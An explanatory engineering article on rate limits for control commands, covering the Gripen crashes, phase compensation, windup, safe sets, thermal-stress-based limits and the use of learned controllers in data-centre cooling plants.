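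Before the rate limit was lowered, the elevator in the unstable configuration had moved at less than 20 degrees per second for over 90% of a recorded run. With the limit set to 20, the elevator moved at that maximum rate for most of the run, and the safety pilot had to take over. An engineer therefore can't prove that a limit is safe by showing that past commands rarely exceeded it, because the limit changes later commands.

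### The Gripen crashes

Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen fighter also has an unstable airframe. Saab, its manufacturer, put software limiters on the commands to the control surfaces so that the hydraulic servos would not reach their own speed limits. *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) gives 45 degrees as the typical phase margin for the control system of an unstable aircraft. By the formula above, a limiter adds 45 degrees of lag, as much as that margin, when the requested rate peaks at 2.2 times the limit.

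A Gripen prototype crashed in February 1989. *The Gripen*, an account by the Aeroseum museum, says that the pilot and the flight control system had begun working against each other. The pilot survived with a broken arm. On 8 August 1993, he was flying the first production Gripen in a display over central Stockholm when it also crashed.

SHK's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official investigation, reconstructs the second crash from the flight recorders. The pilot moved the stick right to level the wings after a slow left turn. His movement was almost the same size as in rehearsal, but it started 2 degrees right of centre and so briefly reached the maximum command. The aircraft rolled about 20 degrees too far. When he corrected this, the control surfaces began to move at their maximum speed, and the delay between stick and response grew. Soon the pilot and the stabilising software were both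 commanding the nose up, and the surfaces could not move fast enough to stop it. The aircraft was out of control about 2.5 seconds after he began to level the wings. He ejected unhurt, but a woman on the ground spent about three weeks in hospital with burns.

A warning light was meant to alert the pilot when the control surfaces had been moving at full speed for some time. Saab had delayed all warnings by about a second to avoid false alarms, and this one came on when the aircraft was already beyond control.

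SHK blamed an imbalance in the control system, which let the pilot give commands faster than the surfaces could carry them out. It said that flaws in the control system had caused both crashes. Saab had known that the aircraft could pitch up out of control, but judged the margin sufficient because it assumed that pilots would not steer in a way that caused this. In simulated landings, Saab had found that the aircraft became very hard to control once the wing surfaces spent more than about 2% of the time at their speed limit. Nobody had studied this thoroughly enough for the rest of the aircraft's flight range.

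The Gripen had conventional control software and a human pilot, but the formula depends only on the ratio between the requested rate and the limit, so it applies equally to a learned controller commanding a slow valve. The assumption that a controller will never give certain commands is also harder to justify for a neural network than for a trained pilot.

### Making the limiter reverse on time

Saab's remedy was phase compensation, which Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996) presented for this type of aircraft in *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft*. The software takes the difference between the signals before and after the limiter, smooths it with a low-pass filter and subtracts it from the incoming request. This keeps the signal entering the limiter close to the command, so the command reverses almost as soon as the request does. A bypass carries the fast components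 of the request around the compensated limiter. FlightGlobal reported that the revised software contained 11 filters, covering pitch, roll and yaw.

Phase compensation corrects the timing of the command but not its size. In the valve example, the command would still cover only about half the range of the request. The filter can also slow the response to a sudden change. Buck notes in a later Saab patent, *Method and apparatus for phase compensation in a vehicle control system*, that the earlier design approaches a new value along an exponential curve. His version behaves like an ordinary limiter after a step.

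The other drawback, an offset between the request and the actuator's position, is more serious for an industrial plant. Klyde and Mitchell report that a simpler US Navy design was sensitive to noise and tended to build up such an offset. When an actuator is moving at its rate limit and the command starts changing in the opposite direction, this design reverses the actuator. Suppose a cooling valve has reached 40% on its way to 80% when the request starts falling gradually to 60%. An ordinary limiter would keep opening the valve, but this one would start to close it, moving it further from the requested position. A pilot looking at the horizon can easily correct the offset, but in a reactor it means too little cooling.

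*Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (2005) reports that later versions can recover a large part of the lost phase with only a minimal temporary offset. Klyde and Mitchell still call such filters a "patch". In a plant, it is usually better to slow the controller until its normal corrections stay below the limit, or to raise the limit if the equipment allows it.

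### Windup

Many controllers add up past errors so they can remove a small error that persists. If a limiter holds the command back, the error lasts longer and the sum keeps growing, which is called windup.

Suppose a vessel is 2 °C too cold and its heating valve is 20% open. The controller has only an integral part, which raises its request by 4 percentage points per second at this error. The limiter lets the valve move by only 2 points per second. After 20 seconds the request is 100% and the valve is at 60%. If a disturbance then makes the vessel 2 °C too hot, the request starts to fall by 4 points per second, but it is still far above the valve position. The valve therefore keeps opening for almost 7 more seconds, to 73%, even though the vessel is too hot.

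The cure is tracking feedback, which engineers also call back-calculation. At each step, the controller compares its request $r_k$ with the limiter's output $u_k$ and corrects its stored sum $I_k$ by part of the difference:

$$I_{k+1} = I_k + K_i\,e_k\,\Delta t + \frac{\Delta t}{T_t}\,(u_k - r_k)$$

Here $e_k$ is the error, $K_i$ is the integral gain and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. The tracking time $T_t$ sets how quickly the sum follows the limiter. When the limiter isn't holding the command back, $u_k$ equals $r_k$ and the last term is zero. With a tracking time of one second, the request in the example settles only 2 points above the valve position, and the valve starts to close within 0.3 seconds of the disturbance.

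Tracking can also prevent the oscillation in the tank. If it is fast enough to keep the request close to the command, swings of any size die out, as long as the valve doesn't reach its end stops. Tracking can't guarantee this for an unstable aircraft or a reactor close to runaway, because the error grows by itself while the actuator is still catching up.

If the tracking time is very short and the controller also reacts to the error's rate of change, a brief spike in a sensor reading can trigger the limiter and wipe out a stored sum that was correct. Tracking also fails if the valve sticks, because the limiter's output keeps moving while the valve doesn't. If the valve has a position sensor, the controller should track the measured position instead.

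Learned and optimising controllers can wind up even without an explicit sum of past errors. A network with internal memory can carry past errors forward. A predictive controller may calculate as if the valve had reached 80% when it is still at 40%, and so underestimate the plant's response. Supervisory controllers have the same problem on a longer timescale. For example, a language model might raise a temperature setpoint by 5 °C every five minutes because the effect so far is too small, while a limiter below it allows only 0.5 °C per minute. At the third request, the requested increases total 15 °C, but the applied setpoint has risen by only 5 °C. It will keep rising for another 20 minutes unless the model withdraws the request. The limiter should therefore report its output and whether it is holding the command back, and the controller should start each decision from that output.

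### Acting earlier

A controller has less time to react when a rate limit slows its commands. With a limit of 2% per second, a valve needs 30 seconds to go from 20% to 80%. If a reactor needs 80% cooling from the moment a feed starts, the controller must start opening the valve 30 seconds earlier. This is easy if the feed is scheduled and the controller looks far enough ahead. A planner that predicts only 20 seconds ahead will start 10 seconds late, and the valve will be only 60% open when the feed starts.

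If the feed starts without warning, the temperature will rise while the valve opens. Suppose the vessel warms by 0.1 °C per second when it has 60 points too little cooling, and proportionally less when the shortfall is smaller. The shortfall shrinks steadily to zero over the 30 seconds, so the temperature rises by half of 0.1 × 30, or 1.5 °C. If the vessel must not exceed 100 °C, it has to be at or below 98.5 °C when the feed starts. In general, the condition is

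$$T \le T_{max} - \frac{c\,(u_d-u)^2}{2R}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, $u$ is the valve position and $u_d$ is the position needed after the disturbance, as long as $u$ is below $u_d$. The constant $c$ is the warming rate per point of missing cooling, here 1/600 °C per second. With the valve already at 50%, the vessel may be at 99.6 °C. With the valve at 20% and a limit of 0.5% per second, it may be at no more than 94 °C.

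The combinations of temperature and valve position that meet this condition form a safe set. From any of them, opening the valve at the fastest permitted rate keeps the vessel at or below 100 °C. Before each command, a safety check predicts the next temperature and valve position. It passes the request if they stay inside the safe set, and otherwise replaces it with the fastest permitted opening. When the plant is too complicated for a formula, a look-ahead calculation uses simulation to check whether the plant would stay safe if the controller carried out the request and then made the fastest permitted safe move at every later step.

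A check on the temperature alone would accept 99.9 °C with the valve at 20%, even though no permitted command could then keep the vessel below 100 °C if the feed started. An optimiser that saves money by running close to a temperature limit with little cooling would choose that condition.

The safe set depends on the assumptions used to calculate it. If the feed could need 100% cooling, the highest safe starting temperature with the valve at 20% falls from 98.5 to 97.3 °C. A 5-second sensor delay lowers it by another 0.5 °C. Disturbances larger than those assumed in the calculation therefore still require an emergency action that bypasses the limiter.

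### Harmful commands that never exceed the limit

A rate limit doesn't stop a slow drift. At 1% per minute, a valve can go from 20% to 80% in an hour without exceeding the rate limit or triggering a speed alarm. Preventing this requires a position limit that is tight enough for current conditions. A valve that may safely open to 80% at full production might need a limit of 40% at low load.

A command can also move up and down indefinitely at the permitted rate. A limit of 1% per minute allows 1,440% of travel a day, or more than 14 full strokes of the valve. If the command cycles between 40% and 60%, it completes 36 cycles a day and about 13,000 a year. If each cycle used 0.001% of a component's fatigue life, a year of cycling would use about 13% of it. By comparison, all the starts of the Vado Ligure turbine used about 5% of its rotor's life per year.

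A travel budget limits this by capping the total distance a command may move over a period. A budget of 200 percentage points a day could work like a tank that holds at most 60 points, refills at 200 points per day and loses one point for each point of travel. After a quiet period has filled the tank, the controller can still move the command from 20% to 80% in one step. If it instead cycles continuously at 1 point per minute, the tank runs out after about 70 minutes.

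Freezing the command when the travel budget runs out could leave a cooling valve almost closed just as the plant needs cooling. It is safer to keep allowing moves in the safe direction, block the others and alert an operator. The controller should also receive the remaining budget as an input so that it doesn't waste travel on small gains. Travel is a better measure of valve wear than of thermal fatigue, because one swing of 60 points usually does more fatigue damage than 60 swings of one point. Where fatigue matters, the budget should count cycles by size.

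Plant operators can detect cycling early by recording the share of time each command moves at its limit. A rising share is a warning of extra lag as well as wear. Klyde and Mitchell plotted a similar record for the elevator in HAVE LIMITS, which differed obviously between the stable and diverging runs.

Moves that are harmless on their own can do damage together. Suppose equal flows of water at 90 °C and 10 °C, each through a valve that is 50% open, mix to give 50 °C. If only the hot valve opens, at 2% per second for 10 seconds, the mixture warms by about 7 °C. If the cold valve also closes at that rate over the same 10 seconds, the mixture warms by 16 °C. Each valve stays within its own limit, but the pipe downstream warms more than twice as fast. A joint limit has to apply to the combined effect, here the calculated rate of change of the mixed temperature.

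Separate rate limits can create a hazard when two commands have to change together. Suppose a burner's fuel valve has to go from 40% to 60% while its air damper goes from 40% to 80%, both at no more than 2% per second. The fuel valve finishes after 10 seconds, when the damper is only at 60%, and the flame has a quarter less air than it needs. Unburnt fuel can then collect in the furnace. The limiter should keep the two moves in proportion, with the fuel rising at 1% per second and the air at 2%, so that both finish after 20 seconds. Boiler controls often go further and hold the fuel back until the air has increased when the load rises.

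Finally, a rate limit set per step can fail when the control interval changes, because the same limit then allows a different speed. With a limit of 2 percentage points per step, a move from 20% to 80% takes 3 seconds at ten steps per second but 5 minutes at one step every 10 seconds, which may be too slow to protect the plant.

Setting the limit in units per second and multiplying it by the measured time since the last step avoids this error but can allow a large jump after a delay. If the software stalls for a minute, a limit of 2% per second allows the next step to change the command by 120 percentage points, more than the valve's whole range. The limiter should therefore also cap the elapsed time it uses, for example at two normal steps. With one-second steps, the command can then move by at most 4 points in the first step after a stall, and the normal limit applies after that.

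## Choosing the limits and putting them into a working plant

An engineer can derive a rate limit from the stress that would damage the equipment. The steel wall in the earlier example was 0.1 m thick and yielded at 400 MPa, and a groove multiplied the stress by 2.8. If the wall heats and cools at the same rate, the metal in the groove stays elastic as long as the stress elsewhere on the surface stays below 400/2.8, or 143 MPa. Reserving 30% of that for pressure and calculation errors leaves 100 MPa.

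Solving the stress formula for the heating rate gives

$$v = \frac{3\,a\,(1-\nu)\,\sigma}{E\,\alpha\,s^2}$$

In this wall, each kelvin per minute of heating adds about 19 MPa of stress, so a limit of 100 MPa allows about 5.2 K per minute. A warm-up of 300 K then takes 57 minutes, compared with 30 minutes at 10 K per minute.

### What the extra 27 minutes buy

Suppose the wall belongs to a 100 MW generating unit that earns $20 per megawatt-hour after fuel. The slower start's extra 27 minutes reduce output by 45 MWh, worth $900. At 10 K per minute, the groove yields in every cycle. If it cracks after 5,000 such cycles and replacing the part costs $10 million including the outage, each fast start uses up $2,000 of the part's life. The slower start uses up almost none, so it is the better choice unless the unit earns more than about $44 per megawatt-hour after fuel, as it might during a power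 shortage.

Most of the benefit comes from the first part of the delay. At 7 K per minute, the warm-up takes 43 minutes and the stress is 133 MPa, so the groove stays elastic. The last 14 minutes add no fatigue life, but they provide a useful margin for error. A trade article in NS Energy, based on information from the boiler maker CMI, warns that fatigue damage is very sensitive to the stress range, which makes any predicted number of starts uncertain.

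Extending a part's life is worth money only if the part would otherwise fail before the plant closes. In a plant that runs for 20 years, 50 fast starts a year use 20% of the part's life. With 300 a year, the part cracks after about 17 years.

The cost of the delay also varies. Taler, Węglowski and colleagues (2015) note that a longer boiler start burns more support fuel, which the $900 does not include. But NS Energy reports that the steam turbine, not the boiler, usually determines how long a cold start takes. If the turbine would have delayed the unit anyway, a slower boiler start costs less than 27 minutes of output.

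### Dividing a machine's life among its starts

One budget has to cover every kind of start a machine makes. At Połaniec, the design rule lets creep and fatigue together use 75% of the turbine's life. Dominiczak and colleagues put creep's share at no more than 20% for one of the rotors, which leaves 55% for fatigue. They calculated an allowable stress at which that rotor could make 911 cold starts, so the 100 cold starts in the design use 11%. If the 3,000 hot starts each used 0.005%, as at Vado Ligure, they would take another 15%. The 700 warm starts could then use about 0.04% each. A fatigue curve gives the allowable stress for that share, and the stress formula then gives the heating rate.

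The resulting rates determine how soon the plant can deliver power. Alstom guaranteed that a start would take no more than 220 minutes after a standstill of over 150 hours, 90 minutes after 8 to 36 hours, and 25 minutes after less than two hours. A buyer who wants shorter times has to accept fewer starts or a shorter equipment life.

### What the standards supply

The European boiler standard EN 12952-3 provides a method for this calculation. According to NS Energy, an engineer enters the part's diameter, thickness, material, pressures and temperatures, and the method gives either the permitted heating and cooling rates for a chosen number of starts or the permitted number of starts for chosen rates. CMI normally assumes 2,000 cold starts over 20 years. If the chosen number of starts is too high, the method gives a negative heating rate, which means that the part can't survive that many starts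 at any rate of heating. The American ASME code is based on continuous operation and doesn't require a fatigue analysis, so a boiler built only to that code may come without a calculated rate.

The permitted rate changes during a start because pressure also stresses the wall. Heating compresses the inner surface while pressure stretches it, so the two partly cancel. During cooling they add up. At its maximum pressure of 15.1 MPa, the Kraków drum that Taler and colleagues studied carries an average stress of roughly 120 MPa around its circumference. If the example wall carried the same pressure stress, and its limits were 100 MPa in compression and 200 MPa in tension, the permitted rates (rounded down) would be:

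| | Without pressure | At full pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | 5.2 K per minute | 11.5 K per minute |
| Cooling | 10.5 K per minute | 4.2 K per minute |

A single fixed limit would have to be 4.2 K per minute. CMI instead programs a pressure ramp that steepens as the pressure rises, which shortens the start without using extra boiler life.

The standard does not cover quenching, in which water that has condensed in a hot superheater suddenly cools part of it. The remedy for that is good drainage. BSI's *Water-tube boilers and auxiliary installations* (2022) is the British version of an edition of the standard that replaced the 2011 one, so an engineer who copies a limit from an old calculation should check it against the current text.

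Makers and suppliers also publish simple rules. Forbes Marshall's *Cold starting the boiler* advises against heating boiler water by more than 100 °C per hour, or 1.7 K per minute. That is about a third of the calculated 5.2 K per minute, and the limit is there for a different reason. Water heats the bottom half of the drum faster than air or steam heats the top half, so the drum bends. The wall formula doesn't account for this bending because it uses only the temperature difference between the inside and outside of the wall. A plant needs the lowest of the limits that apply to it, and calculating the limit for one kind of damage doesn't rule out a lower limit for another.

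### Limiting the metal temperature instead of the valve

The same valve movement can heat metal at very different rates, depending on the temperature and flow of the steam. If opening a valve by one percentage point raises the metal temperature by 1 to 4 K, a limit of 5.2 K per minute allows the valve to move only 1.3 points per minute in the worst case. In the mildest case, the valve could safely move four times as fast. Limiting the change in metal temperature instead of the valve's movement avoids this loss of speed.

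Pressure is easier to control than metal temperature, and in a boiler it determines the temperature of the boiling water, but the relation is highly nonlinear. Raising the pressure from 1 to 2 bar heats the water by about 20 K, while going from 100 to 101 bar heats it by less than 1 K. A fixed limit of 1 bar per minute would therefore allow far too much heating at the beginning of a startup and almost none at the end.

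Measuring the metal is harder because the highest thermal stress is on the inside of the wall, in contact with steam or water. During a steady ramp, a thermometer on the insulated outside of the example wall lags the inner surface by about eight minutes, so a limiter that used only the thermometer's rate of change would react too late. Taler and colleagues describe a system in Kraków that measures the outside temperature of the wall and calculates the temperature and stress on the inside. For the valve casings at Połaniec, the limiter calculates stress from the steam temperature. It treats each temperature change as a small step and adds up the stress that all past steps still cause.

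Without any usable measurement of the metal, the limit has to go on the fluid temperature, or on the valve with the worst-case figure.

### Inside the learned system or outside it

If the limit is part of the learned system, the controller can take it into account when planning. But retraining, a software update or a wrong setting can then remove the limit without anyone noticing. A limiter in separate plant logic stays in place through all of these, as long as the learned system has no permission to change it.

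The limiter at Połaniec runs on its own PLC. It sends limits on the rates of loading and steam heating to the turbine controller and the plant's control system, and it can trip the turbine through the protection system. The refit didn't include new turbine controls, and Dominiczak and colleagues say that such a limiter can be added to a working unit with any control system. However, because the limiter relies on a network link, the receiving controllers need a slow default rate in case the link fails.

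Google applied safety rules to its data-centre cooling in two places. The learned system, which ran in the cloud, checked its commands against a list of constraints from the operators, and the local control system then checked them again against its own list (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later system that Google, its sister company DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane tested in two facilities. The building's control system could alter a command before it reached the equipment. The learner treated that control system as part of the plant, as Kasaura and colleagues recommend for limiters. But during the trials, engineers several times changed the software between the learner and the equipment. After such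 a change, the same command could have a different effect, and the earlier training data no longer matched the plant.

Layers of rules can also contradict each other. The learner had to obey 59 constraints on its commands, and at times no command satisfied them all, so it returned control to the ordinary rules.

It makes sense to set the limit inside the learned system a little lower than the limit in the plant logic. If the learned system heats the example wall at no more than 4.5 K per minute and the plant logic allows 5.2, the warm-up takes 67 minutes instead of 57. The outer limiter then acts only when something has gone wrong, so each intervention can trigger an alarm. If the two limits were equal, it would be hard to tell a fault from normal operation.

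Separate logic gives less protection if both layers read the same thermometer. A sensor that reads too low would mislead them both.

### Handover

A plant with a learned controller usually keeps its old controller as a backup, and switching between them is a transition. The two controllers' settings may both be reasonable but can still be far apart. Gamble and Gao list smooth transfer, which is meant to prevent sudden changes, among the data-centre system's eight safety mechanisms.

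In the Google and Trane trials, the ordinary rules controlled each building by default. The learner took over only after an operator flipped a switch, and it lost control automatically if it broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce a command. A person then had to switch it back on. This manual step prevents a faulty controller from repeatedly taking over and dropping out, which would move the equipment back and forth. Luo and colleagues do not describe a ramp between the rules' setpoints and the learner's.

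The trials also involved frequent handovers, because the learner and the ordinary rules alternated from day to day. The researchers discarded the two hours of data after each handover to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. This makes the comparison of steady running fairer, but it also means the energy results don't cover the transitions.

### Lost sensors

The Google and Trane system could fill a small gap in its readings with an earlier value. This is harmless for many purposes but dangerous for a limiter that works from the rate of change. If a thermometer stops updating for ten minutes while the metal warms at 5 K per minute, the calculated rate is zero, and a limiter that allows faster heating in response will add to the stress. When the reading returns, it jumps by 50 K, which looks like a violent temperature change.

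The limiter should therefore treat an old reading as unknown and either pause the heating or switch to a slow worst-case limit on the valve. It also needs to check for readings that never change. Luo and colleagues found sensors that had stuck at one value and others whose readings jumped suddenly.

Repairing a sensor can cause problems too. In one building, the thermometers in the chillers read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, and the learner had learned to request 47 °F to get 45 °F. If a technician corrected the chiller thermometers, the same request would give 47 °F. The learner would need new data to adjust, and a limiter that compared readings from before and after the repair would register a temperature change that never happened.

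### Restart

A restart, like manual operation, can leave the limiter with the wrong stored command. If the stored command resets to zero, the limiter's first output can close an open valve almost completely.

A safer restart begins with the valve's measured position, which the software copies into the limiter's stored output and the learned controller's inputs. The software also adjusts any stored sum so that the first request equals that position. It then compares the position with the last recorded command. A large difference may mean that somebody moved the valve by hand or that it is stuck, so an operator should find out which before automatic control resumes. If the valve has no position sensor, the operator has to confirm the position before the limiter starts.

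A stress-based limiter has a further problem when it restarts, because it also stores the calculated temperature inside the metal. Suppose it restarts while the example wall is warming at 5.2 K per minute and the surface is 29 K hotter than the wall's average, which corresponds to a stress of 100 MPa. If the software assumes that the whole wall is at the surface temperature, it calculates zero stress and allows up to another 100 MPa. The true stress could then approach 200 MPa.

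This error fades with the wall's seven-minute time constant, so pausing the heating for 20 minutes removes about 95% of it. After a brief interruption, the software can instead reload the saved temperatures and calculate how they have changed since. If it can't, it should assume the largest difference that was possible before the restart.

### Learned controllers in working plants

In 2016, Google began using machine learning to recommend cooling settings in its data centres, and operators decided whether to apply them. By August 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and chose the settings with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfied its constraints. Gamble and Gao report average savings of about 30%, up from 12% at launch. Google confined the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings.

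*Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, describes a separate project from the same year that used a rate limit in a learned controller. The software controlled the air on a data-centre server floor, using a model it learned by trying random fan speeds and valve positions. Every 30 seconds it could change each command by at most a fixed amount, because large changes might wear out the hardware over time. The commands also had to stay within a safe range based on past operation.

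After this exploration, the controller used the model to plan its moves under the same limit. It applied a tanh curve to the permitted steps. This design ran on real equipment eight years before Liao and colleagues tested it on simulated robots in 2026.

The experiment also helps answer the objection that a rate limit slows learning. Three hours of limited exploration produced a better model than a week of ordinary operating data. In comparable conditions, the average cost of power and water, on the paper's own scale, was 110.2 with the exploration model and 117.9 with the model from ordinary data. The ordinary controllers had kept the floor so steady that their data contained little information about it. The exploration was also gentle. With a limit of 2 percentage points per step, for example, three hours of exploration would move each valve by about 360 points in total, or fewer than four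 full strokes.

The reward in the Google and Trane trials counted only the energy used in each five-minute step, so the constraints had to limit wear. A chiller could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. The learned model covered only the next 15 minutes, which was too short to judge whether to switch a chiller on or off, so hand-written rules determined the number of chillers running. The learner set everything else, such as water temperatures and flows.

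Each new setting could also differ from the last by no more than a maximum step. The software picked mostly candidate settings close to the current value. If the permitted steps ran from 0.5 to 8 °F, for example, half of the candidates would be within 2 °F. But larger steps weren't penalised, so the learner would still take one if it had the lowest predicted energy use.

In three-month trials, the learner used about 9% less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned those rules beforehand, so the saving might be larger in an average building. Luo and colleagues do not report how often the chillers started or how far the valves moved, so the effect on wear is unknown.

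More recent examples are smaller or less certain. The saving that Musgrave and colleagues reported for university chillers apparently comes from a model of the plant, not live control. The heating-network agent and the language-model agent in *Narrow and Deep* work on real equipment, but only in a research factory and on a test plant. None of these examples comes from a commercial chemical works or a large power station, where a fast temperature change can do far more damage than in a cooling system.

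### Official guidance

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in total, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This voluntary guidance for owners of critical infrastructure covers the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It advises owners to set safe operating bounds, define thresholds for returning to conventional control, and add failsafes that let an AI system fail without disrupting critical operations. It also says that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for such equipment.

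The guidance contains no limit on how fast a command may change. An owner could follow its advice on operating bounds by setting only position limits, which don't prevent jumps in the command. Switching back to conventional control can also cause a jump. According to the guidance, current international AI standards mostly address office and business computing, so an owner who wants a numerical rate limit has to get it from equipment standards, makers' documents or a damage calculation.

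CISA also recommends keeping a person in the loop when AI actively controls equipment, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. How much an operator can help depends on the kind of damage. An alert operator could stop the heating of a thick wall in time, but only an automatic limit is fast enough to prevent a pressure surge in a pipe.

### What the absence of a reported accident can show

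Neither Gamble and Gao nor Luo and colleagues report an accident or equipment damage caused by the speed of a learned controller's commands, but this is weak evidence of safety. The Google and Trane trials ran for three months at each of two sites, with the learner in control about half the time, for a total of roughly three months under its control. Even if the learner caused one failure a month on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

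Fatigue takes much longer to appear, and running a cooling system is a weak test for it. The learner could set the chilled water to between 40 and 52 °F, a range of less than 7 K. Even an instant jump across that range would cause a stress of no more than 23 MPa in the example wall. The same record is therefore almost no evidence about a controller that heats a boiler by 300 K.

Both accounts also come from the developers, who had no stated duty to report minor damage. If a part cracked years later, the owner might record it as ordinary wear without checking which controller had been running the plant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the evidence on real-world deployments as narrower than the evidence in the rest of the field. The accounts do show that learned controllers can run real cooling plants for months within their constraints.

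An owner can record each command, the calculated stress and the number of starts, and compare the fatigue life used under the learned controller with that used under the old one. A difference would show up after a few dozen starts, long before any metal cracked.
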